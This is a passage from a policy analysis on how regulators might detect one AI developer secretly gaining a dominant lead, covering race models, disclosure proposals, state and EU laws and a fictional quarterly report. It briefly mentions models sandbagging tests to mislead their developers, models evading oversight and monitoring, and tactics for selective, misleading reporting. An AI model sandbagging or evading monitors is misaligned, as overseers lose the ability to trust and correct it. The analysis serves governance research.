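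Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic's policy is to publish regular risk reports. The last report before the announcement of Mythos Preview discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6. How soon the public learns of an internal model therefore depends partly on when Anthropic decides to publish these reports and what it decides they should cover.

### OpenAI's mathematics models

OpenAI has revealed unreleased models through their results. In 2025, one of them reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That August, just after OpenAI launched GPT-5, AI Frontiers noted that the public would have to wait months for this model. OpenAI chose to announce the result, but outsiders learned little else about the model, and published accounts disagree about what it was. AI Frontiers treats it as separate from GPT-5, while Field and colleagues describe it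 as a version of GPT-5. In 2026, outsiders again know of an unreleased OpenAI mathematics model through its results.

A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence of what a model can do, because mathematicians can check it without access to the model. Outsiders have to trust a company more when it reports a benchmark score for an unreleased model. But a proof sets only a lower limit on capability. It does not show how many attempts failed, how much compute the successful one used or how long the company had been using the model. Skill at mathematics also does not establish that the model can do AI research. A developer that wanted to hide its progress could choose not to publish the proofs.

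### What outsiders can observe

Some signs of progress are hard for a developer to hide. Barnett recommends using satellite images, power infrastructure and chip supply records for verification. Outsiders can also look at hiring, prices and product releases, though all of these sources leave important questions open.

| Outside sign | What it can indicate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power supply | Which projects could run very large training jobs or many AI workers | Whether the chips inside serve customers or do research |
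| Chip purchases | Roughly how much compute a project could have | How well its software uses the chips |
| Hiring and departures | Possible automation, if a growing company stops recruiting junior researchers | Whether the company is only cutting costs or moving staff between teams |
| Prices, usage limits and cancelled products | A shortage of compute | Which internal or external work is taking up the capacity |
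| Public releases | The least that the developer's best models can do | How much better its internal models are |

Two product cutbacks in spring 2026 show how ambiguous these signs can be. On 24 March, OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, saying it needed the chips for coding, business customers and an unreleased model codenamed Spud. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped its subscribers from using their plans with certain outside software, citing limited capacity. R&D World plausibly infers that AI companies were directing scarce compute to their most valuable business customers, but a company secretly moving chips into automated research might cut back its products in the same way.

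Hiring is also hard to interpret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that a company could explain mass dismissals as keeping only its most talented people. Prices can mislead too. The leaked drafts described Mythos Preview as very expensive to run, and a company with such a model might charge a high price or delay release even if it had nothing to hide.

Comparing internal models with public ones can also miss how a developer uses them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or maintaining its core systems. A company could sell its best model to everyone and still conceal from customers how much of its research that model did, how freely it could act, and how quickly it was helping to build the next one. *Internal Deployment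 Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that these choices about internal use determine which systems the company can release later, and when.

A few months of concealment matter more when progress is fast. A 15-week delay hides an improvement of about 37% if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the calculation by Stix and colleagues, and about 88% if it rises ninefold each year. In either case, customers would see nothing unusual about the wait, and the data centres could look the same.

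## How knowing a rival's progress changes a race

If a developer had to disclose its progress, its rivals might learn of it as well as the officials who could restrain the developer. A rival only slightly behind might then skip safety tests to catch up, and the leader might skip them to stay ahead. If this effect is large enough, the fifth premise is false, and the regime creates a greater danger than the one it guards against.

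### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. To their surprise, they found that disaster tends to become more likely as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

In the model, each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

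A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The maximum *µ* shows how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so when *µ* is large, a weak team usually cannot catch a strong one that way.

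Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium). If there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, and neither knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of *µ*/(2*e*), or 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), which here is half its capability. Even the most capable team possible is then no more careful than either team was in complete ignorance. The winner's safety level averages 0.5, so the risk is 50%. A team that knows it is weak has little reason to be careful, because its carelessness does harm only if it wins, and it will probably lose. Stronger teams then have to be less careful too, or a weaker team that takes less care might beat them.

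If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at the gap between the two capabilities divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The risk is then 52%. The same formulas give the other risks in the table, which are also for two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if both know both capabilities |
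|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI teams were almost completely ignorant, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Frontier developers now test their own models constantly, so they at least know their own capability fairly well. Disclosure would therefore move them from the second-last column of the table to the last. That adds only two percentage points to the risk in the first row and doubles the risk in the second, but lowers it in the third.

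### Close rivals and distant ones

The averages combine two opposite effects, which are easy to see in single races. With *e* = 1, suppose the two capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0. If neither team knows the other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If both know, the follower would accept almost any risk to win, because losing is as bad for it as a disaster. To stay ahead, the leader must cut its safety level to 0.2, the gap between the two capabilities, so that a follower who takes no precautions can only draw level. This raises the risk of disaster to 80%.

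If the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.3, a leader that does not know this chooses a safety level of 0.7 and runs a 30% risk. A leader that does know can take every precaution and still win, so the risk falls to zero.

Disclosure therefore makes a race more dangerous if the rivals turn out to be close, and safer if they turn out to be far apart. When skill matters a lot, as in the rows with *µ* = 3, a team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. Two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close in capability, which is what leads to large risks when everyone's capability is known.

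Lower enmity helps because a follower that can tolerate its rival's success will not risk everything to prevent it. At *e* = 0.5, the leader can be completely safe whenever the gap is more than half a point. Disclosure still raises the risk at that level of enmity once *µ* exceeds about 1.7. Adding teams can matter more than any of these factors. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row become 70%, 75% and 75%.

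A wide gap is less reassuring if the follower is desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarizes the same research as finding that a wider gap increases the danger when enmity is high. News of a dominant lead might therefore reassure a commercial competitor but alarm a hostile state, which might also consider sabotaging the leader.

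AI companies can already tell from public releases that they are close to one another, so disclosure would change their behaviour mainly if it revealed internal progress that the releases did not show. On this model, a company would cut fewer corners if it learned that a rival it had thought was close was far ahead, and more if it learned that a rival it had thought was behind had almost caught up.

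### Races that luck can decide

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this with a probability of winning that depends on how far ahead a team is. If two teams have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A team that is 0.2 points ahead wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

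This change weakens the case against disclosure. In an example with *e* = 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosing everyone's capability makes the race more dangerous only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, disclosure makes the race safer, and as *m* approaches zero, nobody takes any risk. Even at the opposite extreme, where the higher score always wins, the risk in this example is 49.5% with or without disclosure, according to the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

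When luck plays a larger part in a race, weak teams win more often, which is dangerous because they are less careful. But cutting corners on safety also becomes less worthwhile, and teams that know each other's position quickly respond by taking more precautions. A team that knows only its own capability can never be sure it has no chance of winning, so it keeps taking risks for longer.

Whether disclosure would be dangerous in AI thus depends on how much a small lead matters. An earlier draft of the same research, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research organisation GovAI, considers two possibilities. If developers can reach transformative AI by training known kinds of model with more data and compute, a small lead may be decisive, and hiding it may lower the risk. If they still have to find the right method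 among many, luck matters more and sharing information about capabilities is safer.

The top position in Epoch AI's index has changed often since 2023, which suggests that a small lead does not yet give a company a lasting advantage. That could change if AI systems automated research and the first company to achieve this moved far ahead of its rivals. Disclosure might then be more likely to make companies cut corners, just when governments most needed to know about the lead.

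The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing team may have a powerful and badly tested system. Each team then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful. In the first row of the table, if the loser's precautions counted for as much as the winner's, the risk of disaster with no knowledge would rise from 25% to about 63%. Watching only the leading project would miss much of this danger.

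Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite programme, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states that know they are far behind accept limits on weapons in exchange for civilian technology. In the late 1950s, the United States privately believed it was far behind in missiles and raced to catch up.

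The cases fit the model loosely, since a satellite launch hardly compares with a disaster that affects every country. South Africa is also a weak argument for secrecy. Because its rivals did not know the size of its arsenal, they did not race, but transparency is supposed to expose unnoticed arsenals.

### Racing on false beliefs

All these calculations assume that the teams' beliefs about one another are accurate, at least on average, but real competitors can be badly wrong. In the race between capabilities of 1.4 and 0.3, for example, a leader that believes its rival's capability is 1.2 will cut its safety level to 0.2 and run an 80% risk, when it could have won with no risk. Disclosure would then be a large improvement.

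Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two American weapons programmes that began because of such fears. In August 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt urging work on an atomic bomb, because they feared Germany would build one first. In October 1941, Roosevelt approved the programme that became the Manhattan Project, which used 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year.

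Germany decided against a comparable effort in June 1942. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and its armaments industry needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, who led the German research, also could not rule out that a nuclear reaction would ignite the atmosphere. The Americans, who did not produce their first chain reaction until that December, did not know that their competitor had dropped out. Their physicists had the same fear about the atmosphere. Calculations made ignition look very unlikely, but some remained worried until after the first test in July 1945.

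The second programme was a response to the supposed missile gap. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, believed the United States was in a desperate race. In June 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, compared with about 40 for the United States.

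Belfield thinks that these mistakes brought forward the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and the build-up of long-range missiles by about five years. These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but the cases show how secrecy can prolong a false belief. The Army and Navy doubted the missile gap, but others sidelined their views. The government classified the 1961 estimate above top secret.

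They also show that a developer's own claims about its progress can be worse than silence. Khrushchev's boasts helped provoke the build-up they were meant to discourage. Honest statements can also fail to reassure rivals, who need some way to check them. President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States was ending its biological weapons programme, but Soviet leaders assumed it would cheat and built the largest such programme in history.

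Accurate information may also come too late. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after he learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme, but Belfield knows of no other scientist who resigned for that reason. American missile production did not slow after the 1961 estimate either, and the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Both programmes already had momentum when the information arrived. Disclosure is most likely to prevent a needless race if it comes before governments and companies have committed themselves.

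Several readers of Belfield's post objected to its choice of cases. One argued that it relied on hindsight, since the danger of a Nazi bomb justified the American programme given what people knew at the time, and Belfield largely agreed. Another pointed out that governments also underestimate their rivals, as the United States did when it expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he meant the post as a warning and had not tried to establish whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. If underestimates are just as common, accurate disclosure will sometimes start a race that would not otherwise have happened.

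### Knowledge that lets rivals slow down together

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what its rivals do later. Real companies can watch one another and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study whether this would allow two companies to hold back voluntarily. Several heads of AI companies said in September 2026 that they would favour doing so.

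In one model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and two companies each choose how fast to improve their AI. Disaster becomes possible once the better system gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies can agree to move no faster than safety research, but either could gain customers by breaking the agreement. The main deterrent is that the other would notice and start racing too.

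Secrecy weakens this deterrent because a company that hides its progress until it releases a model can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk of disaster is low enough, both companies prefer to race, so restraint is impossible no matter how soon each learns of the other's progress. If the risk is high enough, restraint can last however long that delay is. At intermediate levels of risk, it can last only if the delay is shorter than a certain limit. Anthropic created a delay of this kind when it used Claude Mythos Preview internally before the public knew of the model.

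Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model, in which a company that stops developing its technology cannot start again. Both companies stop by a definite point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but if detection is too slow, each may keep going because the other does, until disaster is certain. When the companies have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, however, a modest improvement in detection can make matters worse, because each may then prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. Only much faster detection makes it worthwhile to stop early again.

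Two results in these papers support disclosure where the older model counted against it, mainly because of a difference in what rivals can do with the information. Knowing that a competitor is close gives a company a reason to cut corners if it can make only one move, but can help it to hold back safely if it can respond repeatedly. However, both papers assume two companies that know how dangerous their technology is. Real developers have several competitors and disagree about the risk, so they may not agree on when to slow down.

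States might also make a pact like the one analysed in *The IAEA Solution*, in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, whether the two can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them, so they would need a reasonably accurate estimate of that gap to judge such an offer.

### A referee who can act on the information

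None of these models includes a regulator who receives the information and can act on it. A reader in the online discussion *ai arms race* suggested adding one to *Racing to the Precipice*, and two simple cases show why that would matter. In both, the enmity is 1 and the capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0, as in the close race above.

Suppose the teams report their capabilities to a regulator who keeps them confidential. The regulator learns that the race is close, but each team still knows only its own capability. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.6, instead of the 0.2 it would choose if it knew its rival's capability, and the risk stays at 40% instead of rising to 80%. A leak or a hint from the regulator could have the same effect as telling the teams directly.

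Second, if the regulator can also forbid teams to build an AI with a safety level below 0.9, the risk is at most 10%, whatever the teams know about one another. The more capable team still wins. To enforce the rule, the regulator would have to check the teams' precautions as well as their progress. It would also need authority over both teams, which no regulator has if the teams are in rival states.

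The models also leave out other ways to change the race, such as having teams publish all their research, which would remove much of the reward for being first. More importantly for a safeguard against dominance, a disaster in most of these models means an accident with the technology. *Racing to the Precipice* counts it as a success if the winner uses a perfectly safe AI to overpower everyone else, and accounts for the losers' objections only through its enmity term. Disclosure could make an accident somewhat more likely and still reduce the total danger, if it gave governments a good enough chance of stopping such a winner.

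## What developers would have to disclose, and what current laws require

The best evidence that an AI project has a lead is usually in the developer's own records. Several research groups have proposed what developers should report from those records, and California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that cover some of the same information. Both mainly concern accidents, misuse and theft, and only a few of the items would show that one project was pulling ahead.

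### Four kinds of information

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three co-authors, lists facts that developers could report about models doing sensitive work inside their companies. It sorts these facts into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

A developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and where they are much stronger, such as in cyberattacks. It would report the internal models' scores on a few tests relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench, which compares AI systems with human experts on research engineering. It would also report how much of its internal inference (the computing used to run models for its own staff) goes to these models.

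Competitors could learn from these disclosures that a new model was coming, or that a rival was moving chips into research, and hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let a developer tell regulators and auditors about a new model first and the public after a short delay. The developer would publish compute figures only in summary form, or give them to regulators in confidence if even a summary might speed up a race. In the earlier example of a close race, confidential reporting avoided the extra risk that open disclosure caused.

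To disclose usage, the developer would list the kinds of work its models do, from writing code to generating training data. It would also report whether they usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Competitors might use these disclosures to copy a use they had not thought of, and the developer could face criticism if the disclosures showed that its models work with little supervision.

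Under the proposed remedy, developers would publish a general account and give the details to trusted outsiders. Some companies already publish such accounts. OpenAI, for instance, has disclosed that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex itself. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality cannot protect a company from a regulator that objects to what the company discloses, but oversight would be of little use if regulators could not object.

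Information about safety mitigations would include how the company monitors its models and how hard it has tried to defeat that monitoring. An intruder or a misbehaving model could use a detailed description to avoid detection, so under the proposal companies would describe the safeguards that catch violations only to trusted outsiders. They can usually publicly describe training methods that shape a model's behaviour. The outsiders may also find faults that the company missed. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

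On governance, a developer would disclose which uses it forbids, how staff can raise concerns, and roughly how many employees can access its internal models and how senior they are. The number with access is relevant to the risk of a takeover by a small group of insiders. Companies may fear embarrassment, and some might avoid looking for problems they would then have to report. Reviewers could reduce this fear by keeping their findings confidential.

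For companies that find the whole list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues pick out four items that they consider useful and fairly painless to disclose:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it would respond
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safety measures are in place
- how many changes to the training systems human experts review, and by what methods

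The difference in capabilities is directly relevant to measuring a lead, and a fall in expert review may be a sign of automation. But the short list leaves out compute and the length of unsupervised runs, which companies would be more reluctant to reveal. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority. It deserves a higher priority for detecting dominance, because it shows how many weeks or months the company's staff are ahead of its customers.

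### Measuring how much research AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 measures of automated AI research and its effects. One is how a company divides its compute among training, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. If compute for internal inference grows faster than compute for serving customers, AI is probably doing more of the company's own work. Comparing the two helps distinguish automation from general business growth.

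Companies already track their compute closely for budgeting, so the main difficulty in reporting it is sorting it into categories. They also guard the figures. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing even the compute they used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

Another measure is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = (compute costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100

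A company that spends $600 million of a $1 billion research budget on compute has a capital share of 60%. If its compute costs rise to $1.6 billion and its other costs stay at $400 million, the share rises to 80%. The share may have risen because AI took over work that people used to do, but an unusually large training run or more expensive chips would also raise it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggest narrower comparisons. A company could compare what it spends on running research models with what it pays its researchers, or compare the compute used for AI-designed experiments with the compute used for human-designed ones.

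Progress is easiest to see in compute efficiency, measured as the fall in compute needed to reach a given test score. A company that measured it honestly would notice a speed-up like the one Stix and colleagues imagine. Chan and colleagues point out that the measure does not separate AI's contribution from that of better data or larger training runs. It also shows only how much compute a company needs to reach a known level of performance, so it could miss a jump to a higher one.

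Staff numbers may give little warning that AI could soon replace a company's workers. People could become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around them, so the company might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without them. Written permissions, such as whether an AI system may start a training run without approval, are easier to collect, but they may not match practice, because a person can satisfy an approval rule by approving every request without reading it.

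Most of these measures lag behind events, and they can also change at the wrong time. Suppose AI does 19 of every 20 research tasks, but nothing can proceed until people choose the next direction. Measured automation will be high while progress remains ordinary. If AI then learns to choose the direction too, progress may accelerate sharply while measured automation barely rises.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect the more sensitive measures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect each company's secrets but would be almost useless against dominance. If five equally large developers use an average of 20% of their inference internally, each may be using 20%, or four may be using 10% each and the fifth 60%.

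A regulator would also have to decide which reported values are alarming. Anthropic has published figures on its staff's productivity and on AI's role in its development work, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the company has not proposed thresholds at which these figures would trigger limits.

### The figures that would reveal a lead

Four figures from these proposals would be the most useful for detecting a dangerous lead. The gap between a developer's internal and public models shows how far its releases understate its position. The share of compute it uses internally and the share of its research that AI does help predict whether that gap will grow. How long its models run unsupervised gives a rough idea of how much a small team could accomplish with them.

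A lead is a difference between projects, so a regulator would need these figures from all the frontier developers to identify one. The developers would also have to use the same definitions. Otherwise, one company might count a task as automated if AI wrote the first draft, and another only if no person edited the result.

METR has shown that some comparison is possible. For a report covering February and March 2026, it got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first assessment across companies of the risk from internal use of models. All four companies are American, so even a very good comparison of them would leave out Chinese developers and secret state programmes.

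### How soon a report would arrive

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's use of internal models changes significantly. Delaney and colleagues define the trigger more precisely. Under their proposal, a developer would first assess whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes its behaviour harder to predict. If it is riskier and also undermines the developer's existing argument that its internal use is safe, the developer would have 14 days to submit an updated argument. The developer would also send a report every three months, whether or not an update was needed.

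The reporting deadline matters a lot when models stay internal for only a few weeks. Under a 14-day deadline, Anthropic would have had to tell a regulator about Claude Mythos Preview by 10 March 2026, four weeks before the company announced it. Under quarterly reporting, if Anthropic had sent a report just before internal use began, the next would not have been due until late May.

Even a 14-day deadline is slow for some models. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, although OpenAI may have used it internally for longer. If internal use began when the testers received it, a 14-day rule would have given a regulator one week's notice before the release.

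Delaney and colleagues want each report to consider two dangers: an AI system acting against its developer's wishes, and an employee or contractor misusing or stealing a model. For each, the company would assess whether the system or person has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. This is a sensible way to look for sabotage and theft, but it is poorly suited to detecting a project's attempt to gain dominance. If a company's own leaders planned to use its models to gain power, the employees and models carrying out the plan would be following instructions, so they would fall under neither danger.

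### What the laws require

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, passed on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same wording on internal use, according to Delaney and colleagues. In the European Union, the AI Act sets general duties, and a Code of Practice explains how companies can meet them. The table compares the duties relevant to internal use, based on descriptions by Charnock and colleagues, Delaney and colleagues, and the California Legislature.

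| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above a compute threshold, if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the Code applies only to companies that sign it |
| What they report about internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | A confidential summary of the risks | How the model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
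| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | In the report on each model |

Incidents have separate deadlines. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Code allows two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. A few other American states have taken up the subject. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted in June 2025 that Illinois legislators were considering a bill that combined published safety protocols with annual outside audits.

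California's reporting rules exclude some companies that could become dominant. The rules use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations during training and a revenue threshold given in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the bill from shortly before it passed. According to a separate analysis by the California Legislature, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a model, but only large ones must report on internal use. A company without products, like Safe Superintelligence, could stay below the revenue threshold for as long as investors support it. If it released no models, it would not have to publish a transparency report either.

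The reports concern only certain kinds of risk. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the American advocacy group ARI, summarises the law's definition of catastrophic risk as covering attacks with weapons of mass destruction, crimes, such as cyberattacks, that AI commits autonomously, and loss of control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer could be two years ahead of everyone else and truthfully report a low risk of catastrophe if its models were obedient and its safeguards were good.

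The definition of an incident has a similar gap. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or other harm from a catastrophic risk. A foreign state that secretly used stolen weights for research could erase the leader's advantage without the company having to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The company might still have to report the break-in under a general cybersecurity law.

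Even the developers that SB 53 covers have wide discretion. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that a large developer can replace the three-month schedule with a different reasonable one by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The developer also writes its own plan for managing risks from internal use. It must follow that plan, but neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for its contents, according to Delaney and colleagues. If a California developer changes its plan, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

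The public reports may add little to what companies already publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a system card containing the required information satisfies California's rule on transparency reports.

Going by the provisions that these works describe, no law requires any of the four figures that would best reveal a lead.

ARI notes that SB 53 holds developers legally accountable for their own commitments. How much a developer must disclose about the gap between its internal and public models may therefore depend on how much its own policy promises. Anthropic's policy, for example, commits it to reporting on internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones.

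Developers would have to disclose the share of their compute that they use internally. Chan and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires some disclosure of the compute used in training. That information does not show how a company divides its chips between customers and its own research.

**The share of research that AI does.** The European Code comes closest to requiring companies to disclose this share. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that companies must assess, and it includes a question about how they have used a model to develop others. Companies can answer in words, without giving a proportion. Delaney and colleagues also think it is unclear how far the AI Act itself applies to internal use.

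Developers would have to disclose how long their models work unsupervised. California and New York require plans for the risk that a model evades its developer's oversight, but a company can write such a plan without including that information.

### A fictional quarterly report

Suppose a fictional developer called Larkfield sends a regulator more than any law requires. In two successive quarters it reports the following invented figures.

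| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total inference compute, in arbitrary units | 100 | 120 |
| Share of inference used internally | 20% | 45% |
| Changes to the training systems | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of changes that a human expert reviewed | 90% | 40% |
| Typical unsupervised run | 3 hours | 2 days |
| Research staff | 400 | 390 |
| Best internal model's score on a programming test | 60% | 78% |
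| Best public model's score on the same test | 58% | 58% |

Larkfield's internal inference has grown from 20 units to 54, while its inference for customers has fallen from 80 to 66, so it is doing more than serving a growing business. With slightly fewer researchers, it has made three times as many changes to its training systems. Experts reviewed 1,200 changes, up from 900 the previous quarter, but the number of unreviewed changes rose from 100 to 1,800. The gap between the internal and public models has also widened, from two points to 20.

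A regulator could reasonably suspect that AI has taken over much of Larkfield's engineering and that the company is holding back a far better model. There are more ordinary explanations. Larkfield might have spent the extra compute on generating training data or on a long series of safety tests, and many of the 3,000 changes might be trivial. The regulator should ask how fast compute efficiency is improving and what the internal runs were for, and should look at the other developers' reports. If two rivals had similar figures, the whole industry would be speeding up and Larkfield might have no lead.

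Suppose Larkfield wants to avoid attention but is unwilling to lie. It could start by choosing which test to report. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was far ahead of the public models at programming but almost level with them on science questions, where the public models already scored near the maximum. A report that gave only the science result would have been accurate but would have made the model look like a very small advance.

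Larkfield could also test its model under conditions that its researchers never use. The test might allow one attempt at each task, while the researchers let the model try three times and keep any solution that passes an automatic check. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the model would solve 60% of the tasks in the test and about 94% in practice. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true difference would be smaller. The company might instead test an early version of the model, before weeks of further training.

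A developer could also understate its internal use by reporting an average over a short period. Charnock and colleagues suggest using the mean for the month before publication for their own compute figure. Suppose Larkfield used 60% of its inference internally in April and May, then switched most of those chips back to serving customers and used 15% internally in June. If total inference was the same each month, the average for the quarter was 45%, but a report published at the start of July would truthfully give 15%.

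A developer can hide just as much through its definitions. Larkfield could state that unreleased models accounted for only 5% of its research computing, if it gave most of the work to a public model with private tools. It could count a ten-second glance as expert review. It could also report full review of every change to its main training run without mentioning the experiments it used to decide what went into that run.

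A model might even mislead its own developer by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Larkfield would then report a low score in good faith.

Several of the standards that Delaney and colleagues propose would make selective reporting harder. Companies that left out recommended evidence would explain why, since a regulator otherwise cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. They would give the exact instructions, tools and scoring rules for each test in a technical annex, and present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions.

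A regulator could itself set the tests, the number of attempts and the reporting period. It would have to keep replacing the tests, because models soon reach the maximum score. It would still need access to a company's models and records to confirm that a reported score came from the company's best model.

Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because their public statements create a written record that regulators can later use against them. This argument is reasonable for a company that intends to keep doing business under the same laws, but less convincing for one that expects a decisive advantage within a year or two, because the threat of later punishment would hardly matter to it. A selective report is also hard to use as evidence, since each sentence in it may be true.

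## How openly to disclose when disclosure also leaks secrets

Some facts that would reveal an AI project's lead would also help others copy its work. A regulator can learn that a developer's models have improved sharply without learning why, but an expert who wants to check the claim may need to see the training methods. The more people see those methods, the sooner the methods reach competitors, foreign governments and secret projects. How much a transparency regime should publish therefore depends on whether one leader with private knowledge is more dangerous than many rivals who share it.

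### What sharing does to the leader's margin

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected the race to build superintelligent AI to become closer if developers promptly published their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their compute and data, and more of them can build systems close to the best.

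In a close race, one developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but the leader also loses the option of pausing. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test, work that can start only once the rest of the AI is running. A leader that is a year ahead can do this work and still be first, but one that is two months ahead would lose its lead to a competitor that skips it. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

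Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten.

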